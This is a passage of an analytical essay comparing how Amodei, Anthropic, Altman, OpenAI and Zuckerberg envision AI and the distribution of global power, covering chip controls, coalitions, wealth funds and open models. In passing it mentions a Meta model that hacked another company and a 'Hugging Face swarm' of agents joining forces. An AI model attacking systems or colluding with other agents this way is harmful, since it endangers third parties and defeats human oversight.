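Amodei admits that the last entry is awkward for the head of an AI company to write. The second entry, democracies, is the bigger change from 2024, when he treated them mainly as the solution. He now compares them to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it.

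The ranking partly addresses criticism from Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, which called Amodei's view of international relations "shockingly simplistic", a story of good democracies and bad autocracies. It doesn't address the magazine's other complaint, that Amodei was handing AI to the American military under a president who had just invaded one country and was trying to starve another. His worry about democracies is mostly that they will oppress their own citizens. He says much less about what a democracy with overwhelming power might do to foreigners, although he thinks certain offensive uses of autonomous weapons should count as crimes against humanity.

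### Why a balance of power would not be enough

One reason the danger might be smaller than Amodei fears is that nuclear weapons would still deter a conqueror. He replies that powerful AI might find and strike nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. A conqueror might also use it to take over a country through surveillance and propaganda, with no single moment when a nuclear response would make sense. And a government might be unwilling to use nuclear weapons against a drone swarm. He admits that deterrence may hold, but thinks too much is at stake to rely on it.

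The other reason for comfort is that defences will improve too. Drones can fight drones, for example, and better cyberdefence can counter better cyberattacks. Amodei replies that only comparably powerful AI could produce good enough defences, so a country's safety still depends on having such AI. He compares a country without it to mice at war with humans. His argument is most convincing for software, where the stronger AI finds the weakness first, and less convincing for drones, because a country with weaker AI but many more factories might still be able to defend itself.

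Amodei gives two reasons why trying to keep a balance of power in AI would not be enough, even if any defence depends on that balance. The first is that the balance might not last, because recursive self-improvement could put one country too far ahead for others to catch up. In January 2025, he presented recursive self-improvement as a possible way for democracies to keep their lead. A year later, he wrote that the loop had already started and that AI might be one or two years away from building its successor on its own. He now also sees it as a threat, because an authoritarian country might get there first.

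His second reason would apply even if the balance held. In George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, three superstates fight endlessly, none can defeat the others, and the one where the novel is set watches and terrorises its own people. Amodei fears that AI could lead to something similar, with several powers unable to conquer one another but each able to repress a population that has no powerful AI of its own.

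Amodei also wants to help people who live under dictatorships. A balance of power could protect Americans from conquest, but it would do nothing for those people. He thinks that a coalition of the United States and its allies with "predominance in powerful AI" could contain autocracies and limit their abuses, and he wants democratic intelligence services to weaken autocracies from within. But he thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome inside China, and a two-year American lead would not end the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Denying China chips would help somewhat, since mass surveillance also takes computing power. Beyond that, he relies on an international taboo against the worst uses of AI.

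Amodei then says it is possible to hold a stronger position, without quite saying that he holds it: autocracy may be a form of government that people can't accept once powerful AI exists. He compares this with feudalism, which became unworkable in the industrial age. The comparison conflicts with his own argument, because feudalism declined when industry made it a poor way to run a society, whereas he fears that AI will make autocracy work better than ever and almost impossible to overthrow. If autocracy disappears, it will be because people fight it, which was his view in 2024.

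The claim also makes the 2024 bargain, which already threatened an autocrat's hold on power, harder to strike. Zvi, a blogger who follows AI closely, wrote in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that the essay was entirely consistent with what Amodei had said before. The goal is the same, and Amodei still supports chip controls, which he would now keep even if powerful AI were much further away. But in his discussion of power, he no longer offers autocracies anything in return for giving up the contest.

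### Two versions of 2028

On 14 May 2026 Anthropic published *2028*, which compares two scenarios for the year 2028. Anthropic expects AI to have reached the level of Amodei's "country of geniuses" by then. In the scenario it wants, the US government has tightened its chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models. In the other, the government has done neither, or has loosened the controls.

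| | America keeps a commanding lead | China stays close |
|---|---|---|
| Models | American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the gap is growing. | Chinese models are only a few months behind. |
| Chips | Smuggling and remote access are much harder. | Chinese developers still use American chips, at home and in datacenters abroad. |
| Use at home | Powerful AI is at work in finance, healthcare and science. | China puts slightly weaker models to use faster and gains more from them. |
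| Markets abroad | The world economy runs on American AI, and Chinese firms compete only in a few autocracies. | Huawei and Alibaba datacenters spread, especially in poorer countries. |
| Security | America's advantage deters aggression. | Chinese military hackers can disrupt critical infrastructure in most countries. |

The table's right-hand column is close to the situation when Anthropic wrote the paper. The company said American models were at least several months ahead, and in the bad version of 2028 they are still a few months ahead. Much of the danger therefore comes from how powerful AI has become by then, and relatively little from a change in the gap. The paper's introduction describes Chinese companies overtaking America, but the scenario does not.

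Anthropic illustrates the advantage of being first with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected partners in April 2026 that can find weaknesses in software on its own and combine them into an attack. It argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the CCP would have had the first chance to use it against American infrastructure. The company adds that a government can deploy a new AI capability in weeks. This partly answers Arena Magazine's complaint about the 2024 essay, that nobody had explained how quickly better AI becomes military power. That speed is plausible for hacking and for the software that coordinates drones, though a country would still have to build the drones.

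The paper divides the competition into four fronts. The most important is intelligence, meaning which countries develop the most capable models. The others are domestic adoption, global distribution, and resilience, which means keeping a country politically stable while AI changes its economy. Anthropic accepts that China could lose on intelligence and still gain the advantage by using cheaper, slightly weaker models more widely. This is close to the argument in RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, except that RAND puts adoption first. Resilience was new to the company's case for a lead, and the paper says almost nothing about how to achieve it.

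Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, after which one side has won for good, while the company expects an ongoing contest for advantage. This departs from the 2024 essay, which expected the last adversaries to realize they were better off accepting the coalition's terms. But Anthropic uses the word itself a few paragraphs later, and it also describes a cycle that would make an early lead very hard to reverse, so that gaining a large lead once would come close to winning. In this cycle, a commanding lead makes the United States and its allies more attractive partners. More partners mean a larger market for American AI and more weight for the coalition that sets the rules. Talented researchers keep moving to where the best models are, and the lead grows again.

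The weakest part of the cycle is the assumption that a stronger America is a more attractive partner. A country that depends on one supplier for its most important technology may look for a second, as some American allies had already begun to do. Power and trust grow together only if the leading country uses its power with restraint, and Anthropic doesn't discuss what would ensure that.

Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and thinks they will go best when America is far ahead, because America would have more leverage and developers in both countries would feel less pressure to skip safety work. The history of arms control gives some reason for doubt. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to their first limits on long-range nuclear missiles in 1972, after Moscow had reached rough parity. A country that is far behind may see any proposed limit as a way to keep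 it behind.

### A coalition with rules

A month later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei gave the coalition more substance than it had had since 2024. He writes that AI resets "the whole game board" of geopolitics, and that a nation three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. He therefore argues that democracies should build a global coalition and keep making it more attractive to join and less attractive to stay outside.

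Members would freely share chips and chip-making equipment, and cooperate to deny both to adversaries. They would adopt compatible safety rules, so that a company tested in one country would not face very different demands in another. Their police and intelligence services would track terrorists together, and they would defend one another with jointly produced drones, cyberdefences and shared intelligence. Common standards for approving medicines would bring new drugs to patients sooner, and economic cooperation would help if AI destroyed many jobs at once.

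In return, members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it. The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies, gradually admit other countries that met its standards, and ideally come to include the whole world. Each state would keep full authority over its own affairs. Amodei doesn't say that every member must be a democracy, and at one point he writes that the most powerful nations should be democracies or at least have strong protections against AI-driven repression. This is softer than his position in January, when he raised the possibility that autocracy was intolerable in any form, and more practical for a coalition meant to grow.

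The safeguards Amodei has in mind as entry terms for the coalition include a ban on fully autonomous weapons within a country's borders and an end to the state's bulk purchase of personal data for surveillance. He proposes both as changes to American law, so on a strict reading the United States would have to change its laws before it qualified for its own coalition.

Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, an article for the Toda Peace Institute, welcomed Amodei's call for binding regulation but called the international half of the proposal its weakness. A pathogen designed with AI would kill people in member and non-member states alike. Inspectors checking whether countries follow safety rules need access to the places where the risks are, which may be outside the coalition. Countries are also more likely to obey rules they helped to write. Ryan points out that the nuclear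 age produced treaties and inspections that covered rivals as well as friends, and he wants the United Nations to begin work on verification now. He notes that developing countries appear in Amodei's plan only once, as recipients of benefits.

Ryan is right that a coalition of allies can't contain a danger that crosses borders. A coalition that controlled the chips might still control the strongest models for a while, and Amodei could reply that the worst risks will appear in those models first. That reply weakens as other countries catch up, because a model that was dangerous when it led the field is no safer two years later when someone outside the coalition has it. Ryan admits that inspection has always been hard in biology. In 2001, the United States rejected a draft agreement on how to verify the ban on biological weapons, which had taken a decade of work. He takes the difficulty as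 a reason to start early, but it also suggests why Amodei prefers to start with countries that already trust one another.

### The carrot and the coalition since 2024

*Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* singled out the carrot, the offer of AI's benefits in exchange for supporting the coalition, as an idea that nobody, to the writer's knowledge, had published before the 2024 essay. This part of the strategy also changed most over the next two years. In early 2025 Amodei was willing to sell the benefits to Chinese users without asking their government to support the coalition. In January 2026 the discussion of power contained no offer, and in May Anthropic hoped that its lead would give Washington leverage over Beijing.

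In June the carrot returned in a more concrete form. In 2024 Amodei had spoken only of AI's benefits, but now members would get chips, chipmaking machines and help with their defence. The 2024 deal required a rival to stop competing and support the democracies' strategy. The 2026 deal requires it to give up AI-powered repression, which for the CCP would mean dismantling much of the system that keeps it in power. A neutral country with no such system could easily agree to that, so the offer suits undecided countries far better than it suits China, which is left mostly with the stick. In its May paper, Anthropic also asks Washington to restrict Chinese developers' access to American models. This need not prevent a Chinese hospital from renting a model for cancer research, but neither 2026 text repeats the suggestion that one could.

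The texts differ on whether the coalition has come to mean the United States. In the paper's good scenario for 2028, every leading developer is American, the world economy runs on American AI, and America's advantage deters aggression. Allies appear mainly as makers of chips and chip-making equipment, as customers, and as supporters of rules that American companies already follow. This is partly because of the paper's audience, since it asks Congress and the Trump administration for specific policies. The June essay offers allies more, because a member that receives chips can train its own models and so has a share of control, while a country that buys American AI services only has access.

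Even so, the June coalition has no joint body with a say over the strongest models. Each state keeps full authority over its own affairs, so America alone would regulate the companies that build those models, and its allies would have to trust it to do that well. Amodei went further than any of these texts when he talked to CBS that September about joint oversight by several elected governments.

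## OpenAI's case for distributing superintelligence widely

OpenAI's leaders proposed international oversight of the strongest AI systems in May 2023, more than three years before Amodei spoke to CBS about joint oversight. Altman has since made the proposal part of a broader position, that people will be safer if many of them can use advanced AI for their own purposes than if a few companies or governments keep it to themselves. He expects much of this wider access to come from falling prices.

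### The 2023 proposals

Altman first set out this position at length in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which covers benefits, access and control. To spread the benefits, he relied partly on OpenAI's structure, which capped shareholders' returns and put the company under a nonprofit that could override its commercial interests. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in 2025.

Access meant letting other companies build on OpenAI's models and publishing some outright. Altman argued that this would bring better research and "decentralized power". He also argued that releasing weaker models early would give the public, lawmakers and institutions time to adapt while the stakes were low.

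Altman wanted society to agree on "extremely wide bounds" for the use of AI and to give individual users a lot of discretion within them. Society might, for example, ban the use of AI to design pathogens but let users choose how blunt or political their assistants should be. He hoped that the world's institutions would eventually set the bounds, though he thought they would need more expertise first. Until then, OpenAI would in practice set them itself, while running some experiments in gathering outside opinion.

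He said OpenAI would change its plans if releasing models began to do more harm than good, for instance by helping malicious users. He also warned that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence could do grievous harm, which is the fear behind Amodei's entente strategy.

Altman wrote OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) with Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist. It deals mainly with control. They thought that within ten years AI might exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. They expected that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for such systems, with authority over every project above a certain level of capability or computing power. The authority could:

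- inspect systems and require audits
- test whether developers meet safety standards
- restrict how widely a developer deploys a system
- set the level of security that a developer must maintain

Tracking computing power and energy use would help the authority find projects above the threshold. Companies could adopt parts of the regime voluntarily, and individual countries could then impose it, before any international body existed. Below the threshold, companies and open-source projects would need no licences or audits. The authority would leave matters such as what an AI may say to each country.

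They also wanted the leading developers to coordinate. Major governments could set up a joint project for them to enter, or the developers could agree to limit how fast capability grows each year. They wanted strong public oversight of decisions about the strongest systems. They also thought people around the world should decide democratically on the bounds for AI systems, but said they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this.

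Under this scheme, weaker AI would spread freely, while several developers could build the strongest systems under a single inspector. OpenAI's own reasons for building superintelligence suggest that inspection would be harder than the company acknowledges. It says that the cost of building superintelligence falls every year and that the number of builders is growing rapidly. A fixed threshold for inspection would therefore cover more projects each year, and a rising one would exempt systems that had been too dangerous to leave uninspected a few years earlier. OpenAI also says that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime. Finding every project above the threshold would require a milder form of surveillance, which would have to expand as the technology got cheaper.

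### How cheap AI is supposed to spread power

In February 2025, two weeks after the panic over DeepSeek, Altman posted *Three Observations* on his blog. The observations concern the economics of AI:

- A model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each tenfold increase in resources brings about the same gain.
- The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and lower prices lead to much more use.
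- Each equal gain in intelligence is worth more to society than the one before, and the value grows faster than exponentially.

If costs fell tenfold each year, a task that cost $1,000 in 2025 would cost $1 in 2028 and one cent in 2030. Altman's evidence is that the price of processing a piece of text fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Under his rule, the price would have fallen roughly 20-fold over that time, so the rule only loosely describes an uneven trend.

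Altman hopes that AI will spread as the transistor did. Transistors are in almost everything, few people think about the companies that make them, and the gains are widely distributed. Cheap AI would also give individuals more power to pursue their own aims, and by 2035 anyone could call on as much intellectual capacity as everyone combined had in 2025. Altman accepts that this involves trade-offs with safety, but he still leans towards individual empowerment, including more open-source releases, because the other likely path he sees is authoritarian governments using AI to watch and control their people.

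The essay is therefore mostly about access. Altman writes that technology doesn't by itself make people more equal, and that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up". He is open to remedies such as a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI, but adds that driving the price down as far as possible might have much the same effect.

His own observations give a reason to doubt that. If each tenfold increase in resources adds one point of intelligence, a tenfold fall in price each year adds a point a year for anyone with a fixed budget. A person who spends $100 a year on AI and a company that spends $100 million would be six points apart in 2025 and still six apart in 2030, after both had gained five points. If value grows faster than exponentially with intelligence, the company's AI would be worth a larger multiple of the person's AI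 in 2030 than in 2025. The gap would be smaller if both rented the same model, since they would share the cost of training it. Extra points also matter little for a job like checking a medical bill. Even so, falling prices could make everyone better off and leave the largest buyers further ahead.

Four months later, in *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman explains why the price might keep falling. If robots can build datacenters and other robots, the cost of intelligence should eventually come close to the cost of electricity. He says the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, one dollar would buy the electricity for nearly 30,000 queries. Agents that work for hours use far more electricity, and today's prices must also cover chips and research.

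This essay puts alignment first and wide distribution second. Altman favors distribution because he thinks society is resilient and adapts quickly, though he expects people with cheap superintelligence to make plenty of mistakes and some things to go badly wrong. This is the reverse of Bostrom's worry about a singleton, because when millions of people use AI for their own ends, others can see a bad idea fail and avoid it.

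This is the best argument for wide distribution in Altman's essays, but it works only for mistakes that people can survive and learn from. It doesn't cover an engineered plague, which is presumably why he also wants alignment and broad bounds. Before distribution begins, someone must settle what AI systems should be aligned to. Altman says the world should start a conversation about this as soon as possible.

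The sequence also leaves a few laboratories in charge until they judge that alignment is solved. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), a blog post that its author wrote after a discussion with Altman, notes that bloody revolutions often end in authoritarian regimes and argues that people may likewise fail to reach a decentralised future "via centralized means". The post says developers should build the distribution of power into AI from the start. OpenAI does this to some extent by releasing models as it develops them, but its own staff get them first. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported in August that an unreleased OpenAI model, Astra, was behind advances on ten major open problems in mathematics. This head start matters more if the model can also speed up AI research.

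### Altman's coalition of democracies

The contrast with Amodei looks sharpest if one reads only these essays. In July 2024, between the proposals of 2023 and the economics of 2025, Altman wrote in the *Washington Post* that the world had to choose between an AI that the United States and its allies spread and an authoritarian one. "There is no third option," he added. Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*, told Fortune's readers about the steps that he wanted government and industry to take. Altman's coalition would be led from Washington, and it had four tasks:

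- protect models and training data from theft, so that the coalition keeps its lead
- build many more datacenters and power plants, and train more AI researchers and engineers
- settle a policy on export controls, foreign investment, and which chips, data and code may leave the United States
- devise new international ways to set norms, with a role for poorer countries and a continuing dialogue with China

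Much of this resembles Anthropic's position. Altman wanted to keep a lead, suspected that authoritarian governments would use AI to spy on their citizens and attack other countries, and expected America's advantage to attract members to the coalition. He suggested an investment fund to help countries that committed to democratic AI rules expand their own computing capacity. This is similar to the offer of chips in Amodei's coalition of June 2026.

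Altman didn't call for military superiority, however, and he didn't ask rivals to stop competing. He also wanted the coalition to make open-source models readily available to developers in other countries. He thought spreading AI would strengthen the coalition's advantage, since a country that exports the technology also exports the values built into it. Amodei relies much more than Altman does on withholding chips from adversaries.

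In his 2024 article, Altman proposed sharing AI's benefits and access widely while the United States and its allies kept control of the leading models. A year later, in *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that superintelligence should not be too concentrated in any country. These positions are compatible if the American coalition's lead is temporary or if he doesn't consider that lead too much concentration, but he doesn't say which in either text.

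### What OpenAI for Countries offers

In May 2025, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme for governments that want to build on "democratic AI rails" (OpenAI, 2025). It offered help with datacenters in their own countries, a version of ChatGPT adapted to local language and culture, and a national start-up fund with money from both sides. Partner countries would in turn invest in Stargate, OpenAI's datacenter project in the United States, and so in "continued US-led AI leadership". OpenAI would coordinate the deals with the American government and aimed for ten projects in the first phase.

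By January 2026 eleven countries had joined OpenAI for Countries, according to Reuters' *With 'OpenAI for Countries', ChatGPT maker seeks to increase global AI use* (2026), and OpenAI had structured each deal differently. The company describes two of the largest deals in *Introducing Stargate UAE* and *Introducing Stargate Norway*. It announced one of the newest, with Chile, on 17 November 2026.

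| Country | What it gets | Terms or status |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | A one-gigawatt datacenter cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026 | The UAE also invests in Stargate sites in the United States. |
| Norway | A datacenter that OpenAI's partners build | OpenAI is the first customer, and spare capacity goes to users in Britain, the Nordic countries and northern Europe. |
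| Estonia | ChatGPT Edu in secondary schools | The government has agreed to use it across the country. |
| South Korea | A possible warning system for floods and other water disasters | OpenAI was still exploring a deal with the water authority in January 2026. |
| Chile | AI training for civil servants and help for start-ups | The agreement is non-binding and sets no investment. |

Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* that the details of the Chilean deal will come later. OpenAI's announcement says that the US Commerce Department's American SI Exports Program supports the deal, and that OpenAI is an anchor partner in that programme. So this deal, at least, is part of American export policy as well as OpenAI's own plans.

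Most of these agreements spread access to AI. A datacenter in the host country keeps local data there and brings some work and skills, but OpenAI still owns the model and decides what it will do. The host government could seize the buildings, as Amodei has warned. Some of the investment also goes to the United States, so the programme can both widen the use of AI and strengthen America's lead.

"Democratic" here refers to how people use the AI. OpenAI's examples are people's freedom to choose how they work with AI, a free market, and preventing governments from using AI to "amass control". A partner need not be a democracy, and the first, the United Arab Emirates, is a federation of monarchies. OpenAI's *The next phase of Education for Countries* lists the Emirates, with Jordan and Kazakhstan, among the first members of the programme's education branch.

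OpenAI can argue that students in Kazakhstan are better off with ChatGPT than with a model that the Chinese state censors. Its launch announcement presents the programme as a clear alternative to authoritarian AI but doesn't explain how OpenAI would stop a partner government from using AI to gain more control. Amodei's June 2026 coalition, at least on paper, makes safeguards against repression a condition of entry.

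### Concentration of power as the main danger

In 2026 Altman focused less on prices and more on power. According to Voice&Data's *Sam Altman says AI governance will shape the balance of global power*, he told a summit in India in February that democratising AI was a safety strategy as well as an ethical position. He thought that datacenters might hold more of the world's intellectual capacity than people by the end of 2028. He argued that concentrating advanced AI in one company or country would increase the risks for everyone.

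Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, contrasts a future in which a handful of companies use and control superintelligence with one in which people hold power in a decentralised way. He adds, as the two 2025 essays did not, that giving everyone access is not enough, because democratic processes, "not just" the AI companies, must also make the key decisions about AI. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that the principles also justify OpenAI's business decisions, such as buying huge amounts of computing power.

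Infobae's *Sam Altman pide democratizar la IA* (2026) reports on a post from Altman's personal blog that April. He wrote that AGI has something like a ring of power about it, which drives people to do crazy things, and that the only solution he could think of was to share the technology so that nobody has the ring. The two obvious ways to do this, he wrote, were to empower individuals and to keep the democratic system in control.

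Those aims can conflict. A parliament might vote to keep the strongest models from the public, and if millions of people had such models, they might do things that no parliament could stop. Altman partly concedes this in *Our principles*, where he says he can imagine times when OpenAI would have to trade some empowerment for more resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand new threats.

In *Built for broad benefit* (June 2026), Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, promise the most to users. They want to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI, and they want many people, companies, communities and countries to "build, benefit, and hold power". They also return to the 2023 idea of an international organisation, which would now be able to slow frontier development when safety work falls behind. Another goal is to build an automated AI researcher, and they believe AI systems may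 do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. They say alignment research needs such help. But an automated researcher would belong to OpenAI, and it could work against wide distribution by increasing the gap between the company's own systems and the personal AGI it gives everyone else.

In August 2026, Altman described the current fight on a podcast as one of "AI authoritarianism or liberty". News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026) objected that OpenAI keeps its leading models closed, so outsiders cannot inspect them. OpenAI had signed an industry letter supporting open weights a few weeks earlier, and Axios described Altman as trying to take both sides of the dispute over open weights.

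Altman's posts of 14 September went further than his coalition article. Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026) reports that he gave two examples of too much concentration: a laboratory that ends up with too much power, and a country that does. He made no exception for democracies. This is a considerable change since 2024, but a sentence in a social media post is weaker evidence of OpenAI's position than a programme like OpenAI for Countries, which still promotes American leadership.

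A month later he discussed possible endgames for AI with OpenAI's staff. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported the meeting, and 虎嗅网's *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, summarises what two people with knowledge of it said. The three endgames were an international regulator like the IAEA, a merger of the main AI laboratories, and a single company so far ahead that it could stop everyone else. Altman leaned towards the regulator and clearly opposed the dominant company. He also said that OpenAI could not let itself fall behind while it waited for others to agree. The account is second-hand, so it is weaker evidence than the essays he signed. If it is accurate, he would prefer that there were no race but sees no choice for now except to stay in it.

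Altman applied his preference for many centres of power to AI systems too. *AI: OpenAI's 'Trillion AIs' Future* (Parekh, 2026) quotes him as preferring "a trillion AIs of slightly superhuman intelligence" to one vastly superior mind. He argues that society stays robust because many people check one another and work together, and he hopes teams of AI agents will do the same. That depends more on the agents' independence than on their number, since a trillion copies of one model could share the same flaw, or join forces as the Hugging Face swarm did.

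### The ownership objection

Cheap access to AI doesn't change who owns it. A shopkeeper who rents an AI model saves time and money, but the rent goes to the owners of the model and the datacenter. This matters less when her own work is valuable, because she can earn a living and bargain. If AI can do most jobs, her labour may be worth little, and income will go mainly to the people who own the machines. The later question of who would control AI also depends on whether access gives people any real power.

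Ball, an OpenAI employee writing for himself, makes a political version of the objection in *These Parchment Barriers*. He argues that rulers have always needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers and police who obey, officials who do the paperwork, and workers who pay taxes. Autonomous weapons could replace the soldiers, AI could run most of the bureaucracy, and governments could tax datacenters instead of wages. Ordinary people might then have little or no bargaining power, and a cheap AI assistant would not restore it.

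Altman accepts the economic half of this. In March he told an audience that capitalism has depended on some balance of power between labour and capital (Fortune, 2026). His first proposals were low prices and a guaranteed compute budget. The budget is worth more than a subscription because high prices cannot shut its holder out. But somebody else would still own the chips and could reduce the allowance.

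OpenAI gave a fuller reply on 6 April 2026 in a 13-page paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The paper describes its ideas as early and exploratory, and as a starting point that others can challenge through the democratic process. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) lists a public wealth fund, faster social safety nets and quicker building of the electricity grid among the proposals. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) adds that the safety nets would start automatically and that the paper includes plans for containing rogue AI. Angelo's *Sam Altman's big pitch to fix the big AI mess* (2026) reports that the paper also proposes a four-day working week.

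The tax and fund proposals matter most for the objection. According to *OpenAI proposes robot taxes, wealth fund, four day work week*, the paper proposes shifting taxation away from wages and towards corporate income, capital gains and automated labour. This makes sense if machines replace many workers, because a government that relies on payroll taxes would lose revenue just as more people needed its help. AI companies would partly finance the fund, a national body would manage it, and every American citizen would have a direct stake in it. The fund would invest in a diversified range of long-term assets, including AI companies.

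This answers the objection more directly than low prices do, because citizens would own something. How much they would gain depends on the size of the fund. If it paid out 4% of its value each year, it would need about $8.5 trillion to give each of 340 million Americans $1,000 a year. Unless citizens could decide how the fund voted its shares, its managers would hold that power, and citizens would receive payments while control stayed largely where it was.

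OpenAI's texts rely on democratic processes to control AI, and Ball's argument raises a difficulty for that approach. He thinks governments have listened to people because they needed people's labour and consent. If that need disappears, whether a vote about AI has any effect may depend on the goodwill of those who no longer need the voters. That is a reason to build the safeguards early, while officials and companies still depend on the public, and not to treat elections alone as enough.

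Commentators disagreed about OpenAI's motives for publishing the paper. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, described it as an advertisement from a company under pressure to prepare for a stock market listing. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, reported critics who called the ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* was also wary of self-interest, but found the proposals more comprehensive than anything public institutions had produced. OpenAI has an interest in talking about taxes that Congress may never pass, but a public wealth fund could still be a good idea.

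The fund is also limited to Americans, although Altman and Pachocki promise a personal AGI to everyone on Earth. People in other countries would get the assistant but no share in the companies that supply it. The closest thing Altman has proposed for them is the investment fund in his 2024 article, which would have helped governments expand their own computing capacity. That would have given those governments some control as well as access, if they followed the coalition's rules.

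## The visions of Meta, Microsoft, Google DeepMind, xAI and Chinese developers

Like Altman, Zuckerberg wants to spread advanced AI widely, but he sees doing so as the main protection against disaster. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, puts more trust in limits on what AI systems may do. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, wants expert bodies to test the strongest models and all countries to eventually share the same standards. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, and the heads of the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba have made their own cases for openness.

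### Zuckerberg: power to individuals

In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, published in July 2024, Zuckerberg responded to the worry that open models give American technology to China. He argued that closing the models would not stop China from getting them, because America's adversaries are good at espionage, a model fits on a thumb drive, and most technology companies are poorly prepared to stop a theft. He thought a world of closed models would therefore leave the best AI with a few big companies and America's rivals, while start-ups and universities went without.

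Zuckerberg's argument overstates how much theft achieves. A thief has to steal each new model, whereas a published model is available to everyone on the day of its release. But he did identify a weakness in the entente strategy, because a coalition that controls chips would still lose much of its advantage if the models it trained on them leaked.

A year later, in Meta's short post *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025), Zuckerberg shifted his focus from models to users. He wrote that others in the industry, whom he did not name, want to direct superintelligence centrally and automate all valuable work, leaving humanity to live "on a dole of its output". He would rather give each person a superintelligence for their own goals, such as making things or being a better friend. By then he was also more guarded about openness, which Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*,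 took as a sign that Meta might publish less.

On 10 August 2026 Zuckerberg expanded the idea into a general theory of safety in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of about 6,500 words. Chan and Ortutay report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (2026) that it came out days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company. He argues that because people's values conflict, no technology can align with all of them, so a single superintelligence would have to favour some values and could not be benevolent to everyone. Safety, he concludes, must come from a balance of power in which people and institutions with competing interests check one another.

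The first step in the argument is right, but every law also favours some values over others, and people can still tell good governments from bad ones. A single superintelligence that kept the peace and otherwise left people alone, like a liberal version of Bostrom's singleton, might suit most people. Zuckerberg is more persuasive when he points out that, historically, hoping for a kind absolute ruler has usually ended badly.

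He illustrates the theory with a lawyer. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose. If everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are today, when one side can often afford much better representation. He makes the same argument about hackers and businesses. The trade publication PPC Land notes that he compares only the two extremes and never considers broad but unequal access.

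Under Meta's plan, billions of people would get free versions of its AI, while paying users would bid for extra computing power in a "dynamic auction". Zuckerberg expects the auction to put capacity wherever people collectively find it most valuable, but bids also depend on how much money people have. As with Altman's falling prices, everyone could gain while the richest users pulled further ahead. For example, a tenant might get legal help for the first time while her landlord got much better help.

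The lawyer example also assumes that defence gains as much as attack. Zuckerberg has some grounds for thinking this about software, because more people with good tools can find and repair more flaws. He cites Hugging Face, which relied on open models to patch its systems after an attack. He is less sure about biology, where he says there are few precedents. He would control dangerous materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge, and speed up the approval of treatments. He would change the strategy if harmful cases began to appear, but that would be too late for an engineered plague, as would Altman's approach of learning from mistakes.

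His defence against misuse also relies on police and armies having more computing power than criminals, and sometimes better models. He wants laboratories to give the government unfinished versions of new models during training, along with technical staff, so that it can repair critical systems without delaying public release. The state must therefore be stronger than any individual, although he says the balance of power should favour individuals. He would protect freedom by restricting personal AI as little as possible and by offering a private mode that even Meta could not see into. The private mode would shield conversations with an AI, but it would not stop a government from running its own models on camera footage and bank records.

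Zuckerberg's answer to the "dole" is that people will keep working. He argues that computing power will always be limited, so it will make more sense to use it for valuable inventions than for automating existing jobs. This is a reason to expect some work to be left for people, but their labour may still be worth little. But automation can evidently be a very valuable use of computing power. PPC Land reports that Meta's automated advertising tools, which do work that human ad buyers used to do, already bring in more than $75 billion a year.

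Zuckerberg is closer to Amodei on which country should lead than his language about individuals suggests. He wants the United States and its allies to stay ahead, supports export controls on chips, and calls even a two-month advantage "incredibly valuable". His support for export controls is consistent with his 2024 argument, since a million chips are much harder to smuggle than one file.

Zuckerberg and Anthropic disagree about what threatens the American lead. Zuckerberg warns that any policy that delays American releases by even a month could let foreign models pull ahead, though he accepts that a larger lead might leave time to deal with new risks. He opposes limits on foreign open models, and he defends distillation on the principle that anyone may learn from what they can observe. Anthropic wants Washington to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models.

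He also wants the leading AI systems to "encode our values", by which he means American and democratic ones, but insists that a personal agent should share its user's goals, not the company's. These positions are compatible if the main value is freedom of choice. In that case, an official of an authoritarian government could direct his agent as freely as anyone else.

### Rival AI systems as a check

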